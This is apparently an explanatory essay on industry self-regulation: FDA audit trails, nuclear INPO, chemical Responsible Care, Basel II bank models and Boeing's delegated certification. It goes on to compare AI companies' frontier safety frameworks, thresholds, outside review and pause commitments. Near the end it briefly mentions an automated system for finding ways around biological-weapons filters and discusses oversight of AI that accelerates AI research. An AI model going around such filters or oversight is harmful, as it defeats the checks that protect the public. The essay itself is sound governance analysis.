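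Some of the complaints were sound. Pharmaceutical Technology Europe's *The End of the 21 CFR Part 11 Controversy and Confusion?* (2003), an article about the February draft of the policy, describes how FDA's interpretation of the rule had expanded over time. In one draft guidance document, FDA suggested that companies convert their original electronic records into another format to suit the agency's technical capabilities. FDA's withdrawal of that document seems unlikely to have harmed patients.

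According to the same article, industry caused much of the trouble. Many drug companies had not adopted basic software practices, and they resented audit trails that they needed for their own investigations into failed batches. One company had trusted a laboratory system for nearly 20 years when FDA questioned its validation. The company then found that the software rounded numbers incorrectly, which put years of test results in doubt. Some firms were already misreading the February draft as permission to avoid validating systems that other regulations still covered. These examples suggest that part of what industry called an excessive burden was ordinary good practice.

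In the following decade there were serious failures of data integrity, meaning that records were incomplete, altered or false. In 2005 FDA found that Able Laboratories, a generic drug maker in New Jersey, had been replacing failing test results with passing ones. The company recalled all its products and went bankrupt. In 2013 the American subsidiary of Ranbaxy, an Indian manufacturer, pleaded guilty to selling adulterated drugs and making false statements to FDA, and Ranbaxy agreed to pay $500 million. In warning letters to other companies, FDA described deleted files, shared passwords and disabled audit trails. In draft guidance from 2016, the agency reported that its inspectors were increasingly finding such violations.

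Audit trails exist to expose this kind of misconduct, so the failures are the best evidence that FDA went too far when it stopped enforcing the requirement. If it had continued, more laboratories would probably have installed systems that recorded deletions, and inspectors would have had an easier case against those that did not.

But the 2003 decision did not necessarily cause the failures. FDA could still act under its other manufacturing regulations, and it did. It also kept enforcing limits on access, which should have prevented shared passwords. Inspectors found some violations because they had learned to look for them, so a rise in findings may not mean a rise in fraud. British inspectors faced the same problem, although FDA's policy did not bind them. That comparison is imperfect because many factories supply both markets.

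Evidence of intent is even weaker. Some companies may have opposed audit trails because they knew the trails would expose bad practice, but the public record does not show this. Many more may have believed their own complaints, since the Pharmaceutical Technology Europe article describes an industry that did not understand good software practice. Carpenter and Moss would not call it capture when companies sincerely misjudge a safeguard and persuade a regulator to relax it, although those companies have contributed to an error.

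The decision also does not establish a pattern. FDA presented it as temporary, yet it still guides companies more than 23 years later. Industry may have lobbied to keep it, or FDA may have put off a difficult revision. Carpenter and Moss warn against inferring capture merely because a policy lasts, since inertia can also preserve it.

This evidence doesn't prove capture, and most of the decision looks like a sensible correction of a rule that had become too broad. The decision on audit trails is the hardest part to defend. Minutes or internal messages from the industry coalition could show whether companies knew what they were asking patients to give up. Data on which laboratories lacked audit trails after 2003, and what inspectors later found there, could show whether the policy did harm. Neither would settle how much the industry should have spent to make falsified records easier to catch,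 and people who disagree about that can apply the test correctly and still reach different verdicts.

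## What happened when other industries wrote their own rules

It is hard to say whether FDA's retreat from Part 11 harmed patients, because the most useful data are missing. Better records exist for nuclear operators, chemical manufacturers and banks, which have all written standards, plans or risk models for themselves. Researchers have used data on reactor shutdowns, toxic releases and loan defaults to study the results. The Boeing 737 MAX often comes up in the same discussions, but Boeing's employees were checking an aircraft against government-written rules.

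### Nuclear operators and INPO

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Later that year, although no law required it, the companies that ran American reactors founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to police one another. INPO writes standards for running a plant that go beyond the federal rules. About every two years it sends a team that includes experienced operators from other companies to watch a plant's staff at work. INPO then grades the plant from 1 (the best) to 5.

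INPO keeps the grades from the public but reports them to the industry's chief executives. Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010) describes a meeting that every chief executive must attend to discuss the plant evaluations. Michael Morris, chief executive of American Electric Power, told the journal that he always knew what was going on at his two reactors in Michigan but knew less about two of his coal-fired units in Ohio.

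The political scientist Joseph Rees called his 1994 book about INPO *Hostages of Each Other*, because an accident at one plant could ruin the owners of all the others. Under the Price-Anderson Act, if an accident costs more than the plant's own insurance covers, the owners of all the other reactors must help pay. Devanney, who writes a blog about nuclear power, thinks it would be nearly impossible to insure a plant outside INPO. Insurers also refer to INPO's practices when they set premiums, according to *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026).

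INPO can also call on the federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which Rees called the "regulatory gorilla in the closet". King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), report that INPO had twice given the NRC its assessment of a plant. In one of these cases, the NRC ordered the plant to shut down.

Reactors have run far better since INPO began. American plants produced about 56% of their potential output in 1980, 66% in 1990 and 88% in 2000, and the country has not had another meltdown. Camacho cites a 1998 MIT study that modelled INPO's effects and found fewer unexpected shutdowns and more time at full power. An INPO executive estimates that recovering from even a simple emergency shutdown costs roughly $10 million, which means much of what INPO asks for also saves its members money.

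It is hard to credit INPO with the improvement because all the operators joined, leaving nobody to compare them with. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger's *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* describes this problem as typical of concentrated industries, where almost every firm adopts a scheme at the same time. The NRC also tightened its own rules after the accident. Later, many states opened their electricity markets to competition, and larger companies bought up reactors. Lucas Davis and Catherine Wolfram found in 2012 that these market changes were associated with a 10% rise in operating performance. Rees had good evidence about how INPO puts pressure on its members, but nobody can say how much of the improvement would have happened without it.

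Output is also an imperfect measure of safety. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that leaking acid had eaten through about six inches of steel in the lid of the reactor vessel, leaving a thin lining to hold back the coolant. INPO's reviewers and NRC's inspectors had both missed it. Outsiders can't easily look for other misses because INPO's reports are private, and in 1992 a federal appeals court let NRC withhold its copies from a campaign group.

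INPO's reputation is now influencing federal oversight of nuclear safety. NRC's chair, Ho Nieh, told Camacho that INPO's reviews were "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does", and has cited the industry's strong safety culture to justify plans for fewer federal inspections. NRC's *The United States of America Tenth National Report* (2026), the official American report on nuclear safety for an international convention, lists INPO alongside NRC as having prepared it. By April 2026, only one of nine companies in a government pilot programme for new kinds of reactor had joined INPO's programme for suppliers. An adviser to one of the others, Aalo Atomics, said it was too early to commit because the company did not yet understand how NRC would oversee small reactors. If Rees was right that INPO's influence depends on the threat of NRC action, fewer inspections could weaken INPO just as companies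 with no experience of its pressure enter the industry.

### Chemical companies and Responsible Care

The chemical industry had its own disaster in 1984, when gas from a Union Carbide plant killed thousands of people in Bhopal, India. Between 1980 and 1990 the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% to 14%. In 1989 its main American trade association adopted a programme called Responsible Care and required every member to take part.

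Responsible Care had six codes containing more than 100 management practices. The codes specified management processes without setting targets for results. For example, the pollution code required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without giving an amount. King and Lenox remark that a company could meet this by phasing out a solvent or by using less paper in its offices. Each company assessed its own progress once a year and sent the association a report signed by its chief executive. A member of the association's board described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a company that persistently ignored the codes, but at the time of the study it had never done so.

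Many chemical companies didn't join, so King and Lenox could compare members with nonmembers, which isn't possible with INPO. They followed 3,606 plants from 1987 to 1996 using the Toxics Release Inventory, a federal database of factories' reported releases of each listed chemical. They weighted the chemicals by how dangerous they are, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They then predicted each plant's emissions from its industry and number of employees, and measured how far its actual emissions were above or below the prediction.

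Companies that joined the programme polluted more than expected for their industries. They were also larger, better known and more dependent on chemicals, so they had the most to lose from a bad reputation. In King and Lenox's main analysis, members improved more slowly than non-members. In a stricter analysis that controlled for fixed differences between companies, they found no significant effect in either direction. They were therefore cautious about saying that membership did harm, but more confident that it had not sped up improvement.

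The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period. After 1990, non-members improved faster than before, while members kept to their old pace. This may be because Responsible Care shifted regulators' and campaigners' attention to companies that had not joined.

Gamper-Rabindran and Finger object that the stricter analysis depended on the few plants whose status changed during the study. They also distrust the reported output ratios that King and Lenox used to estimate plant size in earlier years, because a plant whose output fell by 20% should have reported 0.8 but might have reported 8 or 80. If companies joined because they were struggling to reduce pollution, a simple comparison would also make the programme look worse than it was.

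In their own study, they dealt with that last problem by looking for reasons to join that were unrelated to the plant being studied. Suppose local pressure forces Dow Chemical to clean up a plant in New Jersey. Joining now costs the whole company less, because it already has to do some of the work. The pressure doesn't directly affect Dow's plant in Louisiana, so that plant gives a fairer test of membership. The method assumes that Dow doesn't copy New Jersey's improvements in Louisiana. If it did, membership would look more effective than it was.

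*Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013) estimated that joining the industry's self-regulation programme raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% compared with similar plants outside it. Pollution at all the plants was falling by about 4% a year, so the increase offset roughly four years of reductions.

The same two economists got the opposite result for accidents. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, estimated that membership prevented about three accidents a year per 100 plants, a reduction of 69.3%. A different method, matching members with similar non-members, gave a reduction of only 0.66 accidents per 100 plants. Both estimates show a benefit, but its size is very uncertain. A benefit makes some sense, because an explosion destroys the company's own equipment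 and injures its own workers, while routine emissions mostly harm people outside the plant. A code that spreads good practice may be enough when companies already want the result.

Critics had blamed the programme's failure to reduce pollution on its lack of outside checks. From 2005 the association required certification by independent auditors, which let researchers test the programme again. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) compared 821 plants inside and outside the programme between 1996 and 2010 and found no statistically discernible effect of certification on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) found no significant effect on accidents at 1,136 plants.

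These results don't rule out a small improvement from certification, which noisy data could hide. But there is reason to expect little improvement, because Responsible Care prescribes neither a technology nor a level of performance (Coglianese and Nash 2006, *Management-Based Strategies*). A company can pass an audit by assessing its risks, training its staff and following its procedures, while releasing as much pollution as before.

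The American Chemistry Council now reports that nearly 1,200 of its members' facilities undergo outside audits. Its *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers* (2025) also reports a 6% cut in hazardous air pollutants since 2017, but does not compare members with non-members. Experience in the 1990s showed how much that comparison matters, since members' emissions were falling then too.

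### States that made factories write pollution plans

In the 1990s, 14 American states required factories to write plans for reducing their use or release of toxic chemicals. This is management-based regulation, which meat plants also face. In Massachusetts, for instance, a factory has to trace how each listed chemical moves through production, look for ways to use less of it, and work out what those changes would cost or save. The factory sets its own goals and does not have to carry out its plan.

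These laws seem to have worked better than Responsible Care, though they sound even weaker. Bennear (2007), in *Are management-based regulations effective?*, followed just over 31,000 manufacturing plants and compared changes in the states that adopted the laws with changes elsewhere. Plants that had to write plans reduced the total weight of their toxic releases more than other plants did. They were also more likely to change their processes to create less waste in the first place, which suggests that the planning uncovered something useful. For example, a manager who has to add up what a solvent costs to buy, store and throw away may discover that the factory is wasting money on it.

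Much of the doubt about this result comes from the data, which plants report themselves. They only have to report a chemical if they handle more than a set amount, such as 10,000 pounds a year for a chemical they use. A plant that cut its use from 10,100 pounds to 9,900 could drop out of the database and appear to have eliminated its releases. To check for this, Bennear looked at whether plants under the new laws reported fewer chemicals. Plants may also report dishonestly. *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior*, a working paper from Brandeis University, argues that closer monitoring can raise or lower reported releases, depending on whether regulators can verify what plants tell them.

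Total weight is also a crude measure, because a plant that replaced 5,000 pounds of a mild solvent would do well on it even if it still released the same few pounds of arsenic. States that pass such laws may also be tightening their other environmental rules at the same time. Following the same plants over the years controls for permanent differences between states, but not for these simultaneous changes.

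Responsible Care and the state laws both let companies set their own goals, yet their results differed. One likely reason is that Responsible Care was voluntary. Chemical companies could join to help their reputation, and the dirtier ones did. Factories covered by a state law had to comply, got no credit for doing so, and could be punished if they had no plan. This explanation remains a guess, because the two sets of studies measured pollution differently and covered different industries.

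### Banks that modelled their own risk

Banks lend mostly other people's money. Regulators require them to fund part of each loan with shareholders' money, called capital, so that shareholders take the first losses when borrowers default. The first international agreement on capital, made in Basel in 1988, required €8 of capital for an ordinary unsecured loan of €100 to a company, however likely the company was to default. Since risky loans pay more interest and needed no more capital, the rule encouraged banks to make them.

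The second agreement, Basel II, came into use in 2007 and tried to fix this by letting large banks use their own models. It works as follows:

1. The bank's model estimates the probability that a borrower will default within a year.
2. An official formula turns that probability into a risk weight, which rises with the risk.
3. The bank multiplies the loan by the risk weight, then holds 8% of the result as capital.

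The bank writes the model that estimates a borrower's chance of default, which is the most important number in a capital formula the bank did not write. If the model estimates a 0.38% chance, the risk weight is about 65%, so a €100 loan needs €5.19 of capital. If it estimated 0.54% for the same borrower, the loan would need €6.09.

A bank had to show that it had used a model internally for at least three years, and supervisors examined each model before the bank could use it to set capital. Supervisors could not examine every model at once, so banks moved their loans to the new system in stages.

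Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2021), in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, used those stages as an experiment. They had records from Germany's central bank on loans of at least €1.5 million, including loans from the 45 German banks that adopted their own models. Sometimes two of these banks lent to the same company in the same year, and only one of the loans had moved to the new system. Both banks were estimating the company's chance of default, which should be the same for both loans because a company that defaults on one loan normally counts as in default on all of them. But only the bank whose loan had moved could hold less capital by giving a lower estimate.

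That bank's estimate was 22% to 29% lower. Between 2008 and 2012, companies whose loans were under the new system defaulted at slightly higher rates, so better borrowers don't explain the low estimates. The gap between estimated and actual defaults was largest among the companies that banks rated safest. Banks gave these companies an average default probability of 0.06%, but 0.53% of them defaulted. Banks needed €1.90 of capital for every €100 of unsecured lending to this group, but would have needed €6.10 based on the actual default rate.

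Behn and colleagues estimate that using actual default rates would have raised the capital requirement for the unsecured part of these loans by €34.7 billion, or 76%. They call this a back-of-the-envelope calculation.

A failure to foresee the financial crisis doesn't seem to explain the optimistic estimates, because the same banks' estimates for loans still under the old system were about right in 2008 and slightly too pessimistic afterwards. Competition for loans may explain some of the optimism. The most optimistic bank tends to offer the best terms and win the loan, so the register would fill up with optimistic estimates even if no bank meant to distort them. Behn and colleagues accept that this may have happened but doubt that it was the full explanation, because banks charged higher interest on the loans under the new system, which suggests they knew these were riskier. Banks that were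 short of capital, and so had more to gain, also gave lower risk estimates for the same company than banks with plenty.

The study covers only one country and doesn't show that anyone committed fraud. It also doesn't settle whether Basel II was a mistake, since banks with their own models increased their lending by about 9% compared with other banks, and some of that lending presumably did good. Even so, it is the clearest evidence among the five cases, because the researchers could compare two answers to the same question and then see what happened.

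It is also the most worrying case for anyone who hopes that official approval will solve the problem. Supervisors looked at one model at a time, so they had few defaults to learn from, and they did not see the interest rates. The European Central Bank later spent five years reviewing large banks' models. The review produced more than 5,000 findings and added €275 billion to the banks' risk-weighted assets (ECB, 2021), which means about €22 billion more capital at a capital requirement of 8%.

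American regulators have since proposed to drop these models for much of what they are used for. RegAlert's *Regulatory Capital Rule* (2026) summarises the March proposal, under which banks would no longer use their own models to calculate capital for loans and for operational failures such as fraud. Hogan Lovells' *Federal banking agencies issue long awaited Basel III endgame reproposal* explains that standard weights, more finely graded than the existing ones, would replace the models.

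### Boeing and delegated checking

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) does not have enough engineers to check every part of a new airliner, so it authorises some of the manufacturer's employees to check parts of the design on its behalf while they stay on the company's payroll. This delegated checking differs from letting industry write the rules. Under Basel II, a bank could change how much capital it had to hold by changing its model. Boeing could not change the safety standard for airliners, but its staff had a large say in whether the 737 MAX met it.

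The FAA at first delegated 28 of the aircraft's 87 certification plans to Boeing. By the end it had delegated 79 of 91, according to the Transportation Department's inspector general.

The new aircraft included software called MCAS that could push the nose down based on a reading from one sensor. Boeing assumed that if MCAS misfired, the pilots would recognise the problem and correct it within seconds. On that assumption, the failure was not classed as catastrophic, so the rules required less protection against it. During development, Boeing made MCAS about four times as powerful, and key FAA certification engineers did not know about the change. False sensor readings then triggered MCAS on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people.

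Investigators found signs that the Boeing employees who did the checking were not free to do it properly. In a 2016 survey, 39% of those who responded said they had perceived undue pressure. In 2021 Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS, although a jury later acquitted the only one charged. By the time Boeing made this admission, Congress had given the FAA the power to approve the individual employees who do the checking and had outlawed interference with their work.

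Two crashes can't show that delegation is worse than the alternative. FAA had relied on manufacturers' employees for decades, and flying became much safer in that time. In January 2020, an official advisory committee concluded that the certification system was effective and that delegation should continue. Government engineers might also have accepted the assumption about pilots, which was consistent with FAA's own guidance. The case for blaming delegation rests mostly on what FAA did not know, because its engineers couldn't question a change to MCAS that nobody had told them about.

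### Five conditions

King and Lenox suspected after their study that self-regulation needs penalties imposed by "informed outsiders." King later listed similar features of successful schemes, including outside pressure and impartial checks, in the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* Lenox's *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (2004) adds that a whole industry often suffers for one firm's failure. These points, together with the need for something to measure, give five conditions for comparing the cases.

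| Case | Regulator able to step in | Outside checking | Penalties for members | Harm shared when one firm fails | Measurable outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INPO | Yes | Staff from rival operators; federal inspectors | Embarrassment, insurance, referral to NRC | Very strong | Shutdowns yes; meltdowns too rare |
| Responsible Care | Over pollution law, not over the codes | None required at first; auditors from 2005 | Expulsion, unused in the 1990s | Strong for reputation | Yes, but self-reported |
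| State pollution plans | Yes | Varied by state | For having no plan | Weak | Yes, but self-reported |
| Basel II | Yes | Supervisors, one model at a time | Rejection or correction of a model | Strong, but the public shares the cost | Yes, after some years |
| Boeing | Yes | Mostly by Boeing's own staff | Refusal of approval | Mostly Boeing's own | Crashes too rare |

A regulator's power to intervene seems to be of little use without independent information about when to use it. Almost every case had a regulator that could step in, including the two that went most clearly wrong. German supervisors could reject a bank's model and the FAA could refuse to certify an aircraft, but neither had enough information to know that it should. The NRC was in a better position because it had its own inspectors and sometimes received INPO's assessments.

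Outside checking helps only if the checker looks at the right thing. INPO's teams include people who run reactors, and they watch the work being done. Responsible Care's auditors check management systems, and the studies detected no change in emissions or accidents after the audits began. Banking supervisors had technical skill and legal authority but reviewed models in isolation. King lists impartial checking as a mark of successful schemes, but the evidence from Responsible Care after 2005 is a reason to ask what the checker measures.

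Penalties are the biggest difference between INPO and the early Responsible Care. A plant that INPO grades badly may pay more for insurance, and its chief executive has to face the other chief executives. But the state pollution plans don't fit well with the idea that penalties make rules work. A factory could be punished for having no plan but not for failing to carry it out, yet releases fell faster. Penalties may matter less where following the rule saves money, as better planning can.

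Shared harm gives firms a reason to watch one another, but they can also respond by improving the industry's image. Barnett and King found in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* that accidents at one chemical company did more harm to others after a major industry crisis, and less once the industry set up Responsible Care. The programme apparently protected companies from one another's accidents during years when its members were cutting pollution no faster than non-members. Fishermen who share a fishery have to leave fish in the water to preserve it, but a trade association protecting a shared reputation can, as King and Lenox observe, work on public perception instead of the problem itself.

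Banking shows another reason why shared harm may be a weak deterrent. A banking crisis hurts every bank, but deposit insurance and government rescues pass part of the loss to the public, while a bank that underestimates its risks keeps all the savings from holding less capital.

Measurable outcomes don't make firms behave well, but they let others find out whether firms do. Researchers discovered the weakness of Responsible Care and Basel II because public agencies had been collecting data on emissions and defaults for other purposes. No such data exist for GAMP, and INPO's cover only ordinary breakdowns. This complicates the comparison, because the two cases with the best evidence of failure are also among the easiest to measure, while nobody can properly test the most admired success.

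### How far the cases go

Five cases are too few to show which of the five conditions matter, because five conditions that are each either present or absent can combine in 32 ways. INPO had nearly all of them at once, so we can't tell from its record which ones made the difference. King and Lenox made the same point about their own research, which covered thousands of plants but only one programme.

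The cases are not a fair sample either. People study INPO because they think it succeeded, and the 737 MAX because it crashed. Nash surveyed American trade associations and found that environmental codes appeared in industries that the public already saw as unsafe or untrustworthy. Industries that quietly wrote rules, whether decent or useless, are missing. Most countries are missing too, since four of the cases are American and the banking data are German.

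A handful of cases can rule out sweeping claims. Bennear's results are hard to reconcile with the view that companies never gain anything from writing their own plans, and the fall in chemical accidents counts against the view that voluntary codes never have any effect. Responsible Care shows that belonging to a safety scheme is poor evidence that a company pollutes less. The German loans show that a regulator can approve a company's method in advance and continue to supervise it, yet still get results that favor the company.

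More tentatively, industry-written rules did best where following them also helped the firm, by preventing reactor shutdowns, chemical accidents or wasted solvents. They did worst where the firm saved money and other people carried the risk. This pattern fits the evidence better than counting how many of the five conditions each case met, but it was found after the results were known, and a sixth case could contradict it.

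## What AI companies' safety frameworks say and who can change them

AI companies' safety frameworks deal mostly with harm to people outside the company, where industry-written rules have the poorest record. The frameworks share a basic procedure. A company names a danger, such as biological weapons, sets a capability threshold for it, and tests new models against that threshold. If a model reaches it, the company adds safeguards, judges whether they are strong enough, and releases the model or holds it back.

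METR, a non-profit that assesses risks from AI models, introduced the idea of such policies in 2023, according to its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Anthropic published the first one that September. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* soon recommended a similar approach, including being ready to pause if safeguards were not in place. OpenAI published its first framework that December. Google DeepMind's followed on 17 May 2024, according to *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0*, an entry in AGORA, a database of AI governance documents.

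Four days later, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each agreed to publish a framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The companies would define the level of risk they considered intolerable and explain how they would stay below it. If they could not, they would not develop or deploy the model. Each company chose its own definitions, and nobody could penalise one that broke its commitments. Shortly before the Paris summit, OpenAI (2025) reported on its progress and called its framework "a living document". METR later counted twelve companies with published policies.

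### One threshold from test to release

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up its own development. It addresses only severe harm, defined as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A model reaches the "High" threshold for biological and chemical weapons if it gives novices meaningful help in making a known threat. A novice is anyone with a basic technical background in the subject, and OpenAI measures the help against the tools available in 2021.

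Suppose OpenAI has trained a new model. It first runs automated tests on a version that almost never refuses dangerous requests, to learn what the model could do for someone who got around the refusals. The test questions cover the stages of making a weapon, from the first idea to the weapon's release, including how to fix problems in the laboratory. OpenAI decides in advance which scores would suggest that the model may have reached the threshold.

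Staff put the results in a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders. The group considers the scores but is not bound by them. It can decide whether the model has crossed the threshold or ask for deeper research, such as a laboratory study.

If the model has crossed the threshold, staff write a Safeguards Report. It lists the ways someone could use the model to cause severe harm, the safeguards against each, how well they work, and the risk that remains. The safeguards might include training the model to refuse, monitoring users, and giving access only to people OpenAI trusts. The advisory group then judges whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. It can recommend release, ask for more tests, or propose stricter conditions. OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision and may reject the group's advice. A committee of the board oversees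 the process.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework gives no figure for how much help is "meaningful" or how much risk may remain. OpenAI promised "stronger requirements" for minimising risk when it announced the current version in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025). But a critique, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, argues that the document "isn't much of a commitment" because its sections on safeguards generally do not specify a level of assurance.

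Companies have decent reasons for leaving numbers out. Anthropic's first policy relied on tests specified in advance, and the company dropped them in 2024 because they could miss new risks or trigger safeguards too early. But without numbers, an outsider who disagrees with a release will struggle to show that the company broke its own rules.

### How three current frameworks compare

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives some powers to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees who own no shares in the company and elect some of its directors. It also names a Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee who runs the policy. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) assigns decisions to an "appropriate governance function" but does not identify it.

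| | Anthropic (July 2026) | Google DeepMind (April 2026) | OpenAI (April 2025, under revision) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whom a model must help to reach the first weapons threshold | People with basic technical backgrounds, such as a science degree | Groups with low to medium resources | Novices with a basic background in the subject |
| Outside review | Required if a risk report covers a model past the AI research threshold and omits important evidence; trustees can also request it | "As needed" | If OpenAI thinks a release warrants it and good testers are available |
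| Who accepts the remaining risk | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer; also the board and trustees if the case relies heavily on rivals' risks | "Appropriate governance function" | Company leadership, on the Safety Advisory Group's advice |
| Notable exception | May fall short of its own recommendations for the industry | May skip the full assessment for low-risk releases, such as to a few trusted testers | May relax safeguards if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable ones |
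| How the text changes | Board approves, after consulting the trustees; changes listed in a log | Internal bodies review it at least yearly | Safety Advisory Group can recommend changes; changes listed in a log |

The thresholds for weapons are worded similarly, but the companies use different baselines. Google DeepMind compares its model with a world without generative AI, and OpenAI compares its model with the tools of 2021. Both baselines avoid the common mistake of comparing each model only with last year's. With that comparison, every new model might add a little help and none would seem to cross the threshold.

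The companies also disagree about which dangers belong in a framework. Google DeepMind has a threshold, which it calls exploratory, for models that could systematically change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations. OpenAI removed persuasion from its framework in April 2025, arguing that it did not fit the company's definition of severe harm and needed solutions across society. It planned to handle persuasion through its usage rules. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, agreed that society had to respond but did not think this let OpenAI "off the hook".

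Anthropic has the most developed rules for outside review. The trustees must approve the reviewers, who may not have a financial interest in the company. Reviewers see almost the whole report and may publish their disagreements. About once a year, a separate review checks whether Anthropic followed its procedures, but not whether its decisions were good.

OpenAI has recently gone beyond its written framework. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), the company describes giving assessors from METR and three other organisations a secure place to work on its premises, with protocols for conflicts of interest, disputes and publication. This improves access, but the April 2025 framework does not oblige OpenAI to continue the arrangement.

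*Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside analysis, welcomes several changes in the latest version of the framework, including tighter security against insiders. It calls the new governance section "thin" and says the framework still depends on internal judgement. The governance section is a single paragraph stating that Google has a well-established structure with clearly defined responsibilities.

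Anthropic's changes are the easiest to follow because the company keeps its old versions online, with marked-up copies showing what it altered. Google DeepMind lists its four versions with dates, but it announced the latest by adding "Updated April 17, 2026" to Flynn, King and Dragan (2025), a post about the previous version.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts that Anthropic originally promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger. Anthropic replaced that promise on 24 February 2026. The policy now has one column for what Anthropic plans to do whatever its rivals do, and another for what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic does not commit to doing what is in the second column on its own.

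The two columns differ most for the more dangerous models. One threshold covers a model that could replace the scarce experts a well-funded team would need to design a new biological or chemical weapon. Anthropic recommends that any developer with such a model make a strong argument that it will not significantly help even well-resourced attackers, including any who steal it. Anthropic itself plans to extend protections at least as strong as its existing ones to more uses, and to advise policymakers on detecting and responding to the threat.

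Anthropic's reason is that overall risk depends on every developer. It argues that if a careful company stopped while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research on the best models. Anthropic concedes that this situation has not yet arisen but considers it likely enough to prepare for.

This is a serious argument, and a promise that a company would probably break is not worth much. But the old promise mattered most in the situation Anthropic describes, because a company hardly needs to bind itself to stop when all its rivals are stopping too. The change is also hard to reconcile with the Seoul commitments, which Anthropic signed, unless the level of risk it considers intolerable depends on what other companies do.

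Anthropic still makes some conditional promises. If it has a model past its threshold for automated AI research, and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay development as needed to contain catastrophic risk. If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models have contained the risk, it will match their safeguards or wait until it can. Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell whether these conditions hold. It also says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases.

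In return, Anthropic now publishes a risk report every three to six months and a roadmap of safety goals. Anthropic (2026) presented the change as a way to increase transparency and accountability. The company calls the goals public targets rather than "hard commitments", and grades its own progress. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, for example, reports that in October 2026, almost three months early, the company finished an automated system for finding ways around its biological weapons filters. To meet the goal, the system had to outperform the outsiders whom Anthropic pays to find such weaknesses.

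### The threshold for automated AI research

Anthropic's policy treats AI that speeds up AI research as a danger because it could bring on all the other dangers quickly. A company crosses the policy's threshold if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if progress doubles, AI research tools are plausibly responsible for much of the increase, and further acceleration is likely.

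Doubling here means making two years' normal progress in one. Suppose computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, for a combined improvement of 9 times. Two years' progress would then be 9 × 9, or 81 times. Doubling each researcher's output might produce much less progress than that, because progress also depends on computing power.

Anthropic revised this definition in April and again in July. The July version makes clear that progress at a steady pace does not count, even if it would have been dramatically slower without AI. Anthropic reasoned that the threshold should detect the start of runaway improvement, and a steady pace is not evidence of that. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from August, lists the revision among the changes since its previous report. The revision narrowed the threshold while Anthropic was approaching it, but the company did not stay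 below it for long.

On 5 November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that Anthropic's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but said they had plausibly already crossed the early warning threshold. Five days later, Anthropic told investors in a filing that it had met the threshold, based on its general pace and the models it expected to build, not on its current models' performance. Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026) points out that the day before the filing, the company had published a safety report on its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, which concluded, with some uncertainty, that the model had not met the threshold. Zinner thinks both statements can be true, since one concerns a single model and the other the direction of the company's research.

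The difference affects when outside review is required. The policy requires a full review when a heavily redacted risk report covers a model that has crossed the threshold. On a literal reading, a company that has crossed because of its pace and its expected models might not yet have a model that triggers this requirement. Anthropic's plans for this threshold do include outside review, along with ambitious security research and complete logs of important AI development work, but they don't include a pause.

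METR's work also shows how much a reviewer may have to leave out. For *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic gave METR access to confidential data but could redact what METR published. METR was allowed to disclose that there were redactions, and it reported that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic wanted to avoid helping other developers go faster, which is sensible when the danger is a race, but readers still have to trust METR's judgement of evidence they cannot see.

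### Safeguards that depend on rivals

All three companies allow for a competitor being less careful. OpenAI may relax its safeguards if it rigorously confirms that another developer has released a model with High or Critical capability without comparable protection. It must also judge that relaxing them would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change, and stay more protective than the other developer. Google DeepMind may count a rival's weak safeguards as a reason to consider its own release less risky, and its framework does not impose OpenAI's conditions. Anthropic may also argue that its models add little to existing risks, but its board and trustees must approve the risk report if this argument plays a major role.

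The companies' reasoning has some merit, because if a dangerous model is already available to anyone, strict safeguards on a second one inconvenience honest users and barely slow an attacker. Google DeepMind adds that some measures protect society only if every relevant company adopts them.

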